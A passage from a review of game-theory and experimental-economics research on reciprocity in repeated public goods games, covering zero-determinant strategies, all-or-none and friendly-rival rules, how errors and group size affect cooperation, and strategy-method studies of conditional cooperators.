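The proportional rule is also graded, but it varies the chance of contributing instead of the amount. Hilbe and colleagues prove in their paper on alliances that a player who uses this rule ends up with almost exactly the average payoff of the other members, whatever those members do.

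All members receive the same share of the pool in every round, so their payoffs differ only by what they put in. After the first round, a proportional player's expected contribution equals the others' average contribution in the previous round. Over a whole game, the player's expected total therefore differs from the others' average total only by the difference between the player's first contribution and the others' average last one. That difference is at most c, no matter how many rounds there are. With c = 10 and a hundred rounds, it is at most 0.1 per round.

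The guarantee covers only the average of the other players' earnings. When four proportional players met a constant defector in the earlier example, each proportional player expected to earn 43 over the game. The other four members averaged 51, a gap within the limit of 10, but the defector among them earned 74. A player who matches the average also still earns little when the average is low.

The rule also does nothing to raise a group's contributions. When all members follow it, the expected number of contributions in each round equals the actual number in the previous round. If one of five players accidentally defects after a round of full cooperation, the expected total is four in every later round. The actual total varies randomly until everybody contributes or nobody does. From four contributors, the group returns to full cooperation with probability 4/5 and ends with no contributions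 with probability 1/5.

If the players vary their amounts instead, the same slip leaves everyone giving 80 percent permanently. Slips accumulate. If each intended contribution fails 1 percent of the time and nobody contributes by accident, expected contributions halve in 69 rounds. Players can avoid this decline by being forgiving or by following a rule that restarts cooperation.

### Rules that tie payoffs together

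The proportional rule belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies, which the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in the repeated two-person game. The name comes from a step in their proof that sets a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, to zero. Hilbe and colleagues extended the idea to groups, and *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2015) did so with a different proof.

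A player who uses one of these strategies forces the long-run payoffs per round to satisfy

others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

whatever strategies the others choose. The baseline l is what every member earns if all of them use the same strategy. The slope s is the amount by which the others' average rises when the player's own payoff rises by 1. The player can choose both numbers within limits, and the choice determines which kind of strategy it is:

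- Fair strategies have s = 1, so l drops out and the player earns the others' average. The proportional rule is one of them.
- Extortionate strategies have l = 0, the payoff when everyone defects, and s between 0 and 1. The others earn only a fraction s of what the player earns.
- Generous strategies have l = rc − c, the payoff when everyone contributes, and s between 0 and 1. If the group falls short of full cooperation, the player loses more than the others do on average.

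In the five-player game, full cooperation gives each player 20 a round. When s = 0.8 and one player averages 10, the others average 8 if that player is extortionate and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 if that player is generous.

Hilbe and colleagues' formulas give these chances of contributing for a player who contributed in the previous round:

| Other members who contributed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
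| Extortionate, s = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Fair (proportional rule) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Generous, s = 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1 |

For a player who defected, the extortionate and generous figures are 0.08 lower and the fair ones are the same. In every row, each additional contributor raises the probability by a constant amount. Under a threshold rule, the probability jumps at the threshold instead, so a player using one cannot tie payoffs together in this way.

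Generous players can recover from mistakes. If one of five defects by accident, the four who contributed each contribute again in the next round with probability 0.87, and the one who defected contributes with probability 0.92. The expected number of contributions is then 4.4, compared with 4 under the proportional rule. The expected shortfall keeps shrinking by 40 percent a round.

A single player has less control over the others' payoffs in a group than in a pair. The largest extortion factor, meaning the ratio of the player's payoff to the others' average, is (n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n) when this is positive. In the five-player game it is 1.71, the same ratio as when a defector earns 24 and the four contributors earn 14 each. Extortion is therefore no more lopsided than defection, though it gives the others a reason to cooperate. Pan and colleagues show that this maximum falls as players join.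 In a pair, a player can also set the opponent's long-run payoff alone. In a public goods game, one player can do this to the others' average only if n is at most 2r/(r − 1), which allows at most three players when r = 3.

### How generous a group can afford to be

Defectors can exploit forgiving players, and the limit on forgiveness depends on group size. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, calculated when a single defector does better than a population of generous players.

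Suppose one constant defector is in a group with n − 1 generous players. Let h be the amount by which each generous player's payoff falls short of full cooperation, and let u be the amount by which the defector's payoff exceeds it. A generous player makes the others' average shortfall equal to s times his or her own. Those others are n − 2 generous players, who each lose h, and the defector, who gains u. So

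((n − 2)h − u)/(n − 1) = sh, which gives u = h[(n − 2) − s(n − 1)].

Since h is positive whenever somebody refuses to contribute, the defector gains if s is less than (n − 2)/(n − 1). Solved for group size, the condition is

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s).

For s = 0.8, the right-hand side is 6. With r = 3 and c = 10, full cooperation still pays each player 20 a round. The defector averages 18.1 in a group of five, and so would do better to cooperate, but averages 23.9 in a group of ten. Players with s = 0.9 forgive less and can deter defection in groups of up to eleven. In general, to deter defection, 1 − s, which measures generosity, must not exceed 1/(n − 1).

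A similar limit applies to forgiving versions of the strictest threshold. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (Sadhukhan, Shukla and Chakraborty, 2021) studies players who follow this threshold but occasionally cooperate when it calls for defection, or defect when it calls for cooperation. With r fixed at 1.5, the range of such strategies that could resist defectors shrank as groups grew from two to twenty. Players in pairs could combine equal amounts of unearned forgiveness and unprovoked defection and still resist defectors, but in larger groups forgiveness was safer.

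Hilbe, Wu and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which players tended to copy those who earned more. Their main simulations had r = 2 and five strategies: always defect, always contribute, the proportional rule, and one extortionate and one generous strategy, both with s = 0.8. In groups of four, generous players could not spread among defectors on their own. A few extortionate or proportional players could establish themselves by chance, since in the long run they earned as much as the defectors around them. Once these players were common enough, generous players took over. Unconditional contributors then drifted in, which let defectors return and restart the cycle.

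In groups of eight, the population ended up with either defectors or extortionate players. Across the group sizes simulated, generous players were the most common type only in groups smaller than six, and that boundary depends on setting s = 0.8. The foothold also depends on the assumption that the game is endless, which makes the model ignore the loss from an unreciprocated first contribution. In the threshold models, that loss eliminates rare reciprocators.

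The decline with group size also appeared when players were not limited to those five strategies. In a second set of simulations, with r = 2.4, new players could use any strategy based on the previous round. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and fell as groups grew. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) reports a similar pattern in a separate model. Players who reacted to their own and others' last moves could coexist with unconditional cooperators and defectors in groups of two, three or four, but the range of starting points that led to coexistence narrowed as the group grew.

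Group size limits how generous a strategy can be, but the effect of that generosity also depends on the return. With a generous strategy like the one in the table above, each round removes a fraction (1 − s)(r − 1) of the expected shortfall. At the limit of generosity, this fraction is (r − 1)/(n − 1). For a group of forty with r = 2, it is less than 3 percent, so even occasional mistakes would pile up. With r = 20, it is 49 percent. A large group can therefore correct mistakes quickly without inviting defectors if r/n stays high.

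Hilbe, Wu and colleagues kept r fixed as groups grew, so their simulations do not show whether generous players would prevail if r grew with n. They acknowledge that larger groups can sustain cooperation in that case, as Pinheiro and colleagues found for the all-or-none rule, but they consider this growth in r unrealistic for many goods, such as common resources.

### Players who coordinate

A player who never changes strategy can still influence a small group. In another simulation, Hilbe and colleagues fixed one member's strategy and let the others adapt. The fixed player earned the most with the proportional rule. In groups of eight, though, the others ended up with much the same mix of strategies whichever rule the fixed player used, except that always contributing led them to defect.

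Players can regain influence by forming an alliance, in which several members agree on one zero-determinant strategy. If k of the n players do so, the earlier equation holds between the allies' average payoff and the outsiders' average, with s replaced by an effective slope:

(s(n − 1) − (k − 1))/(n − k)

In a group of seven with s = 0.9, this is 0.9 for a single player, 0.85 for three allies and 0.7 for five. Larger alliances can therefore create bigger differences between their own payoffs and those of outsiders. In the public goods game, extortion has no upper limit once the allies make up a fraction (r − 1)/r of the group, which is two thirds when r = 3.

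Hilbe and colleagues simulated alliances of different sizes in groups of seven with r = 3, where outsiders used random strategies. Extortionate alliances got furthest ahead of the outsiders, and fair alliances produced the most equal payoffs. But allies earned the most in generous alliances, provided the alliance was large enough. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate when outsiders defect, which also hurts their fellow allies and can set off further retaliation. Generous allies mostly avoid this. Once their alliance reaches a critical size, outsiders do best by being generous too.

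Generosity is still limited within an alliance. If everyone but one player belongs to it, the effective slope is s(n − 1) − (n − 2), which is positive only when s is greater than (n − 2)/(n − 1). Below that value, the outsider gains when the allies lose. The allies also have to agree on a strategy and stick to it, even when one of them could earn more by leaving. Hilbe and colleagues left open how such alliances would form. In the 2015 paper they added that alliances are costly and need their own evolutionary explanation.

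### The objection from continuous contributions

Once players can give any amount, they can respond in many more ways. In *Super-Additive Cooperation*, Charles Efferson, Helen Bernhard and colleagues argue that this freedom undermines reciprocity. In their model, two players take turns transferring part of an endowment to each other, and each transfer doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a response to the partner's most recent transfer.

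Some players match the partner exactly, others escalate by giving somewhat more than they received, and others de-escalate by giving somewhat less. If these are the only possibilities, cooperative players spread and last under a wide range of conditions. The result changes when the model also allows what the paper calls ambiguous reciprocity, giving more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous one did. For example, a player might always give 30 percent of the endowment plus 0.4 times the partner's transfer. Two such players settle at half of full cooperation.

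When the simulations included ambiguous strategies, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Escalating players first became common and gave nearly everything from the start. How strongly they escalated then had little effect on their payoffs, so it drifted, and ambiguous players could invade some of the resulting populations. De-escalating players soon displaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapsed. Lengthening the game from 100 to 1,000 interactions or quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them made little or no difference. Competition between groups could make cooperation last by keeping the ambiguous players from taking over.

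An earlier analysis of pairs, *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, also found a weakness at the cooperative equilibrium. Uncooperative strategies could always invade at the equilibrium point itself, even though a generous strategy earned the highest possible payoff against its own kind.

These results challenge any argument that rests on a contest between one kind of graded reciprocator and unconditional defectors, including the one based on critical shares at the start of this section. A wide range of favourable starting points is less reassuring if a third type can break up cooperation afterwards. Efferson and colleagues studied pairs because they consider them the easiest setting for reciprocity, so they presumably expect groups to do worse. Their simulations do not test this, and one ambiguous member may have less effect in a public goods game, where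 each player responds to an average. But Dong and colleagues found the drift that begins the collapse in groups of four, where it was enough to end cooperation even without ambiguous players.

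## The view that rules which restart cooperation solve the problem

People forget, run late or press the wrong button, so many models give each player a small probability e of making an unintended move, called an execution error. These errors accumulate under the proportional rule, and under the strictest threshold a single error ends cooperation permanently. Players could instead follow a rule that stops cooperation briefly and then restarts it. Pinheiro and colleagues argue that evolution favours such a rule whatever the size of the group.

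### Why errors matter more in large groups

If all n members mean to contribute, the probability that they all do is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate. This probability shrinks as the group grows. Once cooperation has ended under the strictest threshold, practically the only way a group of five can restart it is if all five contribute by mistake in the same round. With a 5 percent error rate, that happens about once in 3.2 million rounds.

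Choi and Huhh calculate that cooperation under this rule lasts 1/(1 − (1 − e)ⁿw) rounds on average. The next table uses w = 0.96, so an error-free group would cooperate for 25 rounds.

| Group size | Rounds with at least one error, e = 1% | Rounds with at least one error, e = 5% | Average rounds of cooperation, e = 1% | Average rounds of cooperation, e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 11.5 | 3.9 |
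| 10 | 10% | 40% | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 2.8 | 1.1 |

### The rule that evolved

Pinheiro and colleagues let players use any rule based on the last round's total, which gives 2ⁿ⁺² rules, from 16 for pairs to 4,096 for groups of ten. Their population had 100 members, who formed random groups of two to ten and tended to copy players with higher payoffs. New rules appeared so rarely that each one either died out or took over before the next arrived. Pinheiro and colleagues could therefore calculate how much time the population would spend under each rule. They set w at 0.96 and the error rate at 5 percent.

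The rules that prevailed mostly fitted the all-or-none pattern, in which players contribute only after a unanimous round, whether everyone contributed or everyone defected. As groups grew, the response to intermediate numbers of contributors became less settled, but players still contributed after full cooperation or full defection. In groups of five, this held for error rates up to about 20 percent. Above 10 percent, players also became more tolerant, defecting after a narrower range of outcomes, presumably because unanimous rounds had become too rare to wait for.

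The all-or-none rule recovers quickly because every member responds to the same total. Under the strictest threshold, each player counts only the others' contributions. If one player in a group of five fails to contribute by mistake, that player counts four contributions while everyone else counts three, so their next moves differ.

*Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2016) extends win-stay-lose-shift to groups in another way, by assuming that players who made the same move last round expect to choose alike again. Under this assumption, a group of three returns to full cooperation after a unanimous round but settles at two contributors and one defector after a mixed round.

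### How errors guard against drift

Errors also help the all-or-none rule by stopping unconditional contributors from spreading by chance. Without errors, an unconditional contributor in an all-or-none group behaves and earns like everyone else. After an error, the all-or-none players defect while the unconditional contributor keeps contributing. Because one player is contributing instead of none, the others continue to defect. With the payoffs from the five-player game, the contributor loses 4 a round and each of the others gains 6. At a 5 percent error rate, this lasts about 25 rounds on average, until the contributor defects by mistake and everyone starts cooperating again. Unconditional contributors therefore earn less and cannot become common enough for defectors to exploit them.

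Choi and Huhh found a similar benefit for threshold rules. Without errors, strict and lenient reciprocators behave identically once defectors are gone. When an error makes the strict players stop contributing, a lenient player contributes alone for a round and loses as a result. Selection then acts against lenient players before they can accumulate.

Errors can also protect lenient reciprocators from defectors. In the five-player game with a threshold of three and w = 0.9, a lone defector earns 240 without errors, compared with 200 for joining the followers. Suppose instead that followers fail to contribute 1 percent of the time. In a group of five followers, cooperation survives any single error and lasts 9.9 rounds on average. A constant defector already brings contributions down to the threshold, so the next error by anyone else ends cooperation, after 7.4 rounds on average. The defector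 then earns 175, compared with 196 for a follower.

This works only if the error rate falls within a certain range. In this example, it must exceed about 0.6 percent, because rarer errors would not end the free ride soon enough. The range depends on the threshold, and more lenient thresholds both need and can withstand higher error rates. The strictest threshold needs only an error rate above zero, but the highest rate it can withstand falls quickly as groups grow. With r = 2 and w = 0.96, it resists defectors at error rates up to 23 percent in groups of four, but only up to 1.7 percent in groups of forty.

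Choi and Huhh assume that only reciprocators make errors, reasoning that contributing requires an action and defecting does not. They also set aside the question of how reciprocators become common. A rule can also be stable without producing much cooperation. At a 5 percent error rate, strict reciprocators in the five-player game can keep defectors out, but with w = 0.96 they cooperate for only about four of their 25 expected rounds.

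### Starting among defectors

The all-or-none rule does badly when it is rare. A single follower among constant defectors contributes every other round throughout the game because it keeps seeing unanimous defection, whereas a follower of the strictest threshold rule would contribute once and stop.

This makes the critical share higher. In a long game without errors, following the rule in a group with a defector costs c(1 − r/n) every second round, so it is only worthwhile when all n − 1 other members follow it too. Weighing these cases by how often they occur under random grouping gives the critical share:

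p* = [(1 − r/n)/(r − 1)]^(1/(n − 1))

For five players with r = 3, this is 67 percent, compared with 39 percent for the strictest threshold at w = 0.9. For forty players with r = 2, it is 99.9 percent. A longer game does not help, because the losses among defectors continue until the game ends. This fits Pinheiro and colleagues' finding that, in groups of five, the critical share fell as r rose but changed little with other parameters when games were long.

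Their populations nevertheless reached the all-or-none rule. In a population of 100, a rule can exceed its critical share by chance, and another rule can also replace the defectors before all-or-none players replace it. The calculations show that the all-or-none rule does well over a very long run of invasions, but not that a few followers can spread among defectors.

### Does it work in groups of any size?

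Pinheiro and colleagues conclude that the rule dominates "independently of the group size." Their main comparison of group sizes fixed r/n at 0.85, which makes the dilemma mild in large groups. Defecting saves a player 0.15c at every group size, while full cooperation earns each player 0.7c in a pair and 7.5c in a group of ten. A rule that wastes many rounds can still do well in large groups because the remaining rounds earn so much.

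The number of wasted rounds is easy to calculate. In an all-or-none group, after the first round, either all members intend to contribute or all intend to defect. In both cases the outcome is unanimous if nobody errs or if everybody does, so the members intend to contribute in the next round with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ + eⁿ.

At a 5 percent error rate, the probability that every member acts as intended in a given round is 0.77 for groups of five, 0.60 for groups of ten and 0.13 for groups of forty. The rule is meant to restore cooperation two rounds after an error, but in a group of forty, further errors usually prevent this. All forty members have to defect in the same round before anyone contributes again, which takes about eight attempts on average, and the next round of intended cooperation has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error.

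Errors also weaken the threat that deters defectors. If errors have already disrupted cooperation in most rounds, a defector does little extra damage. The next table compares a member of an all-or-none group with a constant defector among n − 1 all-or-none players, in an endless game where everyone, including the defector, can err.

| Group size | Members intend to contribute, e = 5% | Contributions actually made, e = 5% | Lowest r that deters a defector, no errors | Lowest r that deters a defector, e = 5% |
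|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 59% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 13% | 17% | 2.0 | 7.6 |

With r/n at 0.85, r is 34 for a group of forty, so the rule easily deters defectors. Each member earns about 5.5c a round, compared with 33c under full cooperation. With r fixed at 3, the rule deters defectors in groups of ten but not in groups of forty. If the error rate were 1 percent, a group of forty would need an r of only 2.4, so 3 would be enough. The claim about group size is right for goods that keep most of their value to each member as the group grows, or for groups that hardly ever make errors. It is wrong for large groups that divide a fixed benefit and make errors at the rate Pinheiro and colleagues assumed.

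### Remembering more than one round

Players can punish defection for longer if they look back further. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) started from three properties that a good rule should have. Its followers should keep cooperating with one another, return to cooperation within a set number of rounds after an error, and respond to any defection by defecting for at least that many rounds. They proved that, for groups of any size, only one family of rules has all three properties. Players who follow these rules contribute only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone contributed or no one did. With k = 1, this is the rule that Pinheiro and colleagues found.

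When errors are very rare and the game is endless, no strategy can do better against such a group than following the rule, provided that k is large enough. For the public goods game, the condition of Hilbe and colleagues becomes

k ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

A group of forty needs a memory k of 1 if r is 2, and 5 if r is 1.2. For a fixed r, the required memory barely changes with group size, because it approaches 1/(r − 1) in very large groups.

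A longer memory also lowers the critical share. Followers in a group with a defector contribute only once every k + 1 rounds, so k(r − 1) replaces r − 1 in the formula for p*. For five players with r = 3, the critical share falls from 67 percent at k = 1 to 56 percent at k = 2 and 39 percent at k = 9.

But each error now interrupts cooperation for longer, because the group intends to contribute only after k unanimous rounds in a row. The probability of this is [(1 − e)ⁿ + eⁿ]ᵏ. At a 5 percent error rate, a group of five intends to contribute in 77 percent of rounds with k = 1, 60 percent with k = 2 and only 10 percent with k = 9. Hilbe and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the error rate approach zero. Their result shows that long memory can make cooperation stable at low returns, but in a large group with ordinary errors, the pauses could take up nearly the whole game.

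Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, examined the effect of memory across strategies rather than on one particular rule. They compared the chance that a randomly chosen cooperative strategy could resist every uncooperative one with the chance that a defecting strategy could resist every other kind. Longer memory favoured the cooperative strategies because it let players punish rare defections more effectively. Larger groups favoured the defecting ones, even though the total benefit of each contribution stayed fixed as groups grew.

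They then let memory evolve in a population of ten, where each contribution cost 1 and produced a total benefit of 1.2. When members played in pairs, memory lengthened and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played in a single group, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations and defection remained dominant. The single group is an extreme case because its members compete for influence only with each other. Stewart and Plotkin show that some cooperative strategies can resist invasion in groups of any size if the population is much larger than the group, but these strategies make up a smaller fraction of all strategies as groups grow.

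### Friendly rivals

Even when the all-or-none rule deters defectors, it lets them earn more than the other members of their group, because players who follow the rule keep offering cooperation. Murase and Baek wanted a strategy that never allows this but still leads to cooperation almost all the time when everyone in the group uses it. They call such a strategy a friendly rival.

A friendly rival is automatically safe from a single deviator. If everyone else uses it, the deviator cannot earn more in the long run than the others do. The group's average cannot exceed the payoff from full cooperation, so the deviator's long-run payoff cannot exceed it either.

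The strategy that Murase and Baek constructed has five rules:

- Cooperate if everyone did so in the last round.
- Accept punishment by contributing if nobody has defected more often than you since the last round of full cooperation.
- Punish by defecting if somebody has defected more often than you since then.
- Recover cooperation if you find a chance, which means contributing when all players but one have just done so after a long run of defection.
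- Defect in all other circumstances.

The first three rules apply only while the players' numbers of defections over the remembered rounds differ by less than n.

Suppose one of three cooperating players defects by mistake. In the next round, that player contributes and the other two defect. All three have now defected once, so they are even and contribute again. Cooperation resumes as quickly as under the all-or-none rule, but this strategy penalizes the player who made the mistake. If a player defects on purpose and never makes amends, the others contribute once without getting that player to cooperate, then stop. Contributions therefore end in a group with a constant defector, much as under the strictest threshold, so the strategy still depends on most players following it.

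The memory requirement comes from repeated errors. The players must remember the last round of full cooperation until they are even again, and a new error can occur just before they are. To recover from n − 1 errors in alternate rounds, they need to remember 2n − 1 rounds, or 79 for a group of forty. Every friendly rival needs to remember at least n rounds. Murase and Baek had earlier looked for a similar strategy for three players in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018), because direct extensions of tit-for-tat lead to wasteful retaliation after an error.

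Players do not have to remember the exact order of moves, since the rules mostly use last-round behaviour and differences in the number of defections, but they have to know who defected. The all-or-none rule needs only the total number of defections, which may be all that members of a large group can observe.

With one error per 10,000 moves, players using the strategy cooperated fully 99.9 percent of the time in pairs, 99.7 percent in groups of three and 97.8 percent in groups of four. An all-or-none group of four would cooperate fully 99.9 percent of the time at the same error rate, so the advantage of friendly rivalry is that it resists exploitation. Murase and Baek show that their strategy can also repeatedly exploit all-or-none players in a group of n if those players look back fewer than 2n − 2 rounds, or fewer than eight in a group of five.

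More frequent errors could be a serious problem for large groups. Once everyone is defecting, n − 1 of the n players have to contribute by mistake in the same round before cooperation can resume. If each player's error rate is e, the chance of this is about neⁿ⁻¹, or one in 20 million for a group of five when e is 1 percent. The strategy works in theory because losing cooperation requires at least n errors, which is even less likely when e is tiny. But the number of ways errors can combine also rises with n, and Murase and Baek acknowledge that this may limit the size of group that can use the strategy.

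In Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations of three-player games, friendly rivals outcompeted all the strategies based on only the previous round, across a broad range of benefits and population sizes. Murase and Baek also tested friendly rivals against 5 million random strategies with the same five-round memory, and none was more likely to take over than a neutral mutation. They have not proved that this holds for every possible strategy in groups of three or more.

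These simulations included the strategy from the start. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, asked whether friendly rivals would evolve without being supplied in two-player games. Only about four in 10 million strategies with a three-round memory are friendly rivals. They played a minor role when everyone in the population interacted with everyone else, but became dominant when the population was divided into groups whose members played in pairs with one another and sometimes copied outsiders. Players in these groups had to be strict enough to compete with one another and cooperative enough for their group to do well against others.

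### Evolution in 2026 models

Population size and mutation may matter more than these studies suggest. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that payoffs stayed low in many pairwise dilemmas when populations had 100 players and mutations were rare. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 percent, players who remembered one round reached nearly full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when cooperators gave up almost as much as their partners gained. The greater variety of strategies broke up defecting populations and slowed the drift towards unconditional contributors. Pinheiro and colleagues assumed a population of 100 and rare mutations in their main calculations, so they may have understated how well reciprocity can do. However, Nowak studied only pairs, and more frequent mutation would not reduce the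 number of errors in a group of forty.

Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, studied groups of 3 to 16 members. Their populations began with only defectors but could evolve unconditional contributors, players who match the others' average contribution, and "hump-shaped" players. Hump-shaped players match the average only up to about half, then give less as others give more. About a tenth of participants in experiments behave this way. Full cooperation was worth more in larger groups, and in the main examples the group received most of the benefit only once contributions passed about half of the maximum.

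Matchers made up 96 percent of the population in groups of four. In groups of twelve, hump-shaped players made up 56 percent and unconditional contributors 23 percent, and contributions averaged 56 percent of the maximum. In groups of sixteen, defectors were the most common type and contributions fell to 5 percent. When Otsubo and colleagues left out the hump-shaped players, defectors already prevailed in groups of nine.

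Hump-shaped players exploit generous players, but they also make unconditional contribution worthwhile. A group of only hump-shaped players stops just short of the level at which the benefit arrives, and adding one unconditional contributor is enough to reach it. That contributor can gain more than the contribution costs, so some unconditional contributors survive alongside the hump-shaped players, and together they keep defectors out. Adding hump-shaped players also helped when benefits rose steadily with contributions, as in the ordinary public goods game, though there they coexisted with matchers too. The simulations included no all-or-none players or friendly rivals, so they do not show whether a rule that restarts cooperation would have survived in groups of sixteen.

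## The view that most people are willing to match what others give

In the models described so far, reciprocators contribute because they can benefit in later rounds. Many experimental economists think that most people prefer to give more when others do, even if they play only once, with strangers, and can't benefit later.

### The strategy method

Someone who contributes little in ordinary play may be selfish or may expect little from the others, so their contribution does not reveal whether they are willing to match what others give. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, took expectations out of the decision with a version of the strategy method that asks people what they would contribute at each possible level of giving by the rest of the group.

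The subjects were 44 first-year students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to divide between a private account and a shared project, with a marginal return of 0.4. A contributed token therefore cost its owner 0.6 and earned the other three members 1.2 between them. After ten test questions, which everyone answered correctly, each student made two decisions:

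- an unconditional contribution, which was a single number from 0 to 20
- a contribution table, which listed what the student would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20

A roll of a four-sided die then selected one member of each group. The other three gave their unconditional contributions, and the selected member gave the amount their table listed for the average of those contributions. Suppose the three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member's table listed 5 for that average. The project then received 23 tokens and paid 9.2 to each member. The fourth member finished with 24.2 tokens, but would have finished with 27.2 by giving nothing.

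Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student money, and none could bring a later reward, because the students knew that they would play only once. A selfish student should have entered 21 zeros. Thirteen students (30 percent) did, and Fischbacher and colleagues classified them as free riders. They classified 22 (50 percent) as conditional cooperators. Six more had hump-shaped tables, in which contributions peaked when the others gave about 10 tokens. The last three fitted none of these types.

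Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. Only four of the 22 matched it exactly at every level, and 12 percent of the entries in the group's tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues called this a "self-serving bias" and suspected that it helps explain why contributions fall over repeated rounds.

The free riders still gave 2 tokens on average in the unconditional decision, compared with 8.4 for the conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish person might give in the hope of prompting the fourth member to give more. But this would leave the person worse off even if the fourth member matched the other three members' average exactly, because three extra tokens would prompt only one more, and those four tokens would return 1.6 to the person who gave three.

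### How common matching is

A sample of 44 gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the share of free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that researchers had not always used the same criteria to classify contribution tables. A table that rises most of the way and then dips, for example, could count as either conditional cooperation or a hump.

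Thöni and Volk's revised scheme uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a person's contributions follow a straight line as the others' average rises. The scheme sorts people into five types: conditional cooperators, free riders, people with hump-shaped tables, unconditional cooperators (who always give the same positive amount) and a remainder. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while unconditional cooperation above the minimum was very rare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) puts the average share of conditional cooperators at 62 percent. It also reports a further replication in Lausanne and warns that many people also match contributions made by computers.

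Later studies looked beyond Swiss students. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, recruited American workers online through Mechanical Turk. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, used samples chosen to represent adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) describes an online survey in Hungary, mostly of students, with no money at stake. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers 134 villages in Honduras.

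| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Lausanne participants | 845 | 76% | 10% |
| American online workers | 232 | 79% | 14% |
| Hungarian volunteers | 265 | 80% | 7% |
| Adults in six countries | 7,236 | 82% | at most 15% |
| Honduran villagers | about 2,600 | 48% | 8.5% |

The six-country study is the best evidence that matching is not limited to students. It used the same group size and marginal return as the Zurich experiment and classed 82 percent of participants as matching what others gave. That figure is generous because it includes anyone whose contributions rose at all with the others' average. Another 15 percent did not respond to what others gave, a group that could include people who always gave the same positive amount as well as free riders. The remaining 3 percent gave less when others gave more.

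The Honduran figures are not directly comparable, because they come from how villagers responded to one another over repeated rounds. Some villagers may have matched what others gave to protect their own future income. Two fifths of the villagers fitted none of the named types. Free riders made up about a quarter of the players whose groups settled into low cooperation, and were practically absent where cooperation stayed high. *Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) repeated the Zurich experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

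These shares also depend on what counts as cooperation. The Hungarian paper argues that people who consistently give less than everyone else should not be called cooperators. Under its stricter categories, 43 percent matched the others exactly, 17 percent always gave at least as much, and 14 percent responded to the others' contributions but never exceeded them. The figure for exact matching is surprisingly high, since only about one person in ten matched exactly in Zurich and Lausanne, where doing so cost real money. The paper cites evidence that payment rarely changes average contributions, but it may still affect this answer, since it is easy to promise to match others exactly when no money is at stake.

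### Whether the same people keep matching

If matching reflects a lasting preference, people should give similar answers months later. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) summarizes several studies that tested this. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok tested people three times over five months. Half stayed in the same category throughout, and 71 percent of those were conditional cooperators, so a little over a third of all participants were conditional cooperators all three times. In another study, 59 to 66 percent of people kept their type after four months, depending on the version of the game.

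A person's type helps to predict later behaviour, but a single test misclassifies many people. When Muller and colleagues had people fill out strategies for five successive games, only 37 percent chose the same one every time, though 69 percent of those who matched in an earlier game also matched in the fifth. Two further studies found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

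Eichenseer and Moser tested whether people behave consistently across games by giving the same people a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, the first player sends or keeps, and the second player can respond differently to each choice. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the other player gets 30. A conditional cooperator, as second player, sends only if the first player does.

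Of the people who matched in this game, 93 percent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, but so were 60 percent of everyone else. Most of the inconsistency between the two games came from the 78 people who always kept as second player in the dilemma. Only 27 of them were free riders in the public goods game, and 44 were conditional cooperators.

Eichenseer and Moser suspect that the public goods game's longer list of questions confuses some selfish people, making them look cooperative. The difference could also arise partly because people can give a few tokens in the public goods game but must match fully or not at all in the dilemma. They found that nearly 80 percent of strong matchers in the public goods game also matched in the dilemma, compared with 50 percent of weak matchers, who gave clearly less than others did. Many people classified as conditional cooperators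 may be willing to match only when they can do so by giving a little.

### Why anyone would match without a future

To explain matching, economists have proposed motives that depend on what other people do, because neither plain altruism nor a simple pleasure in giving explains it. Standard theories of altruism predict people will give less once they learn others are already contributing.

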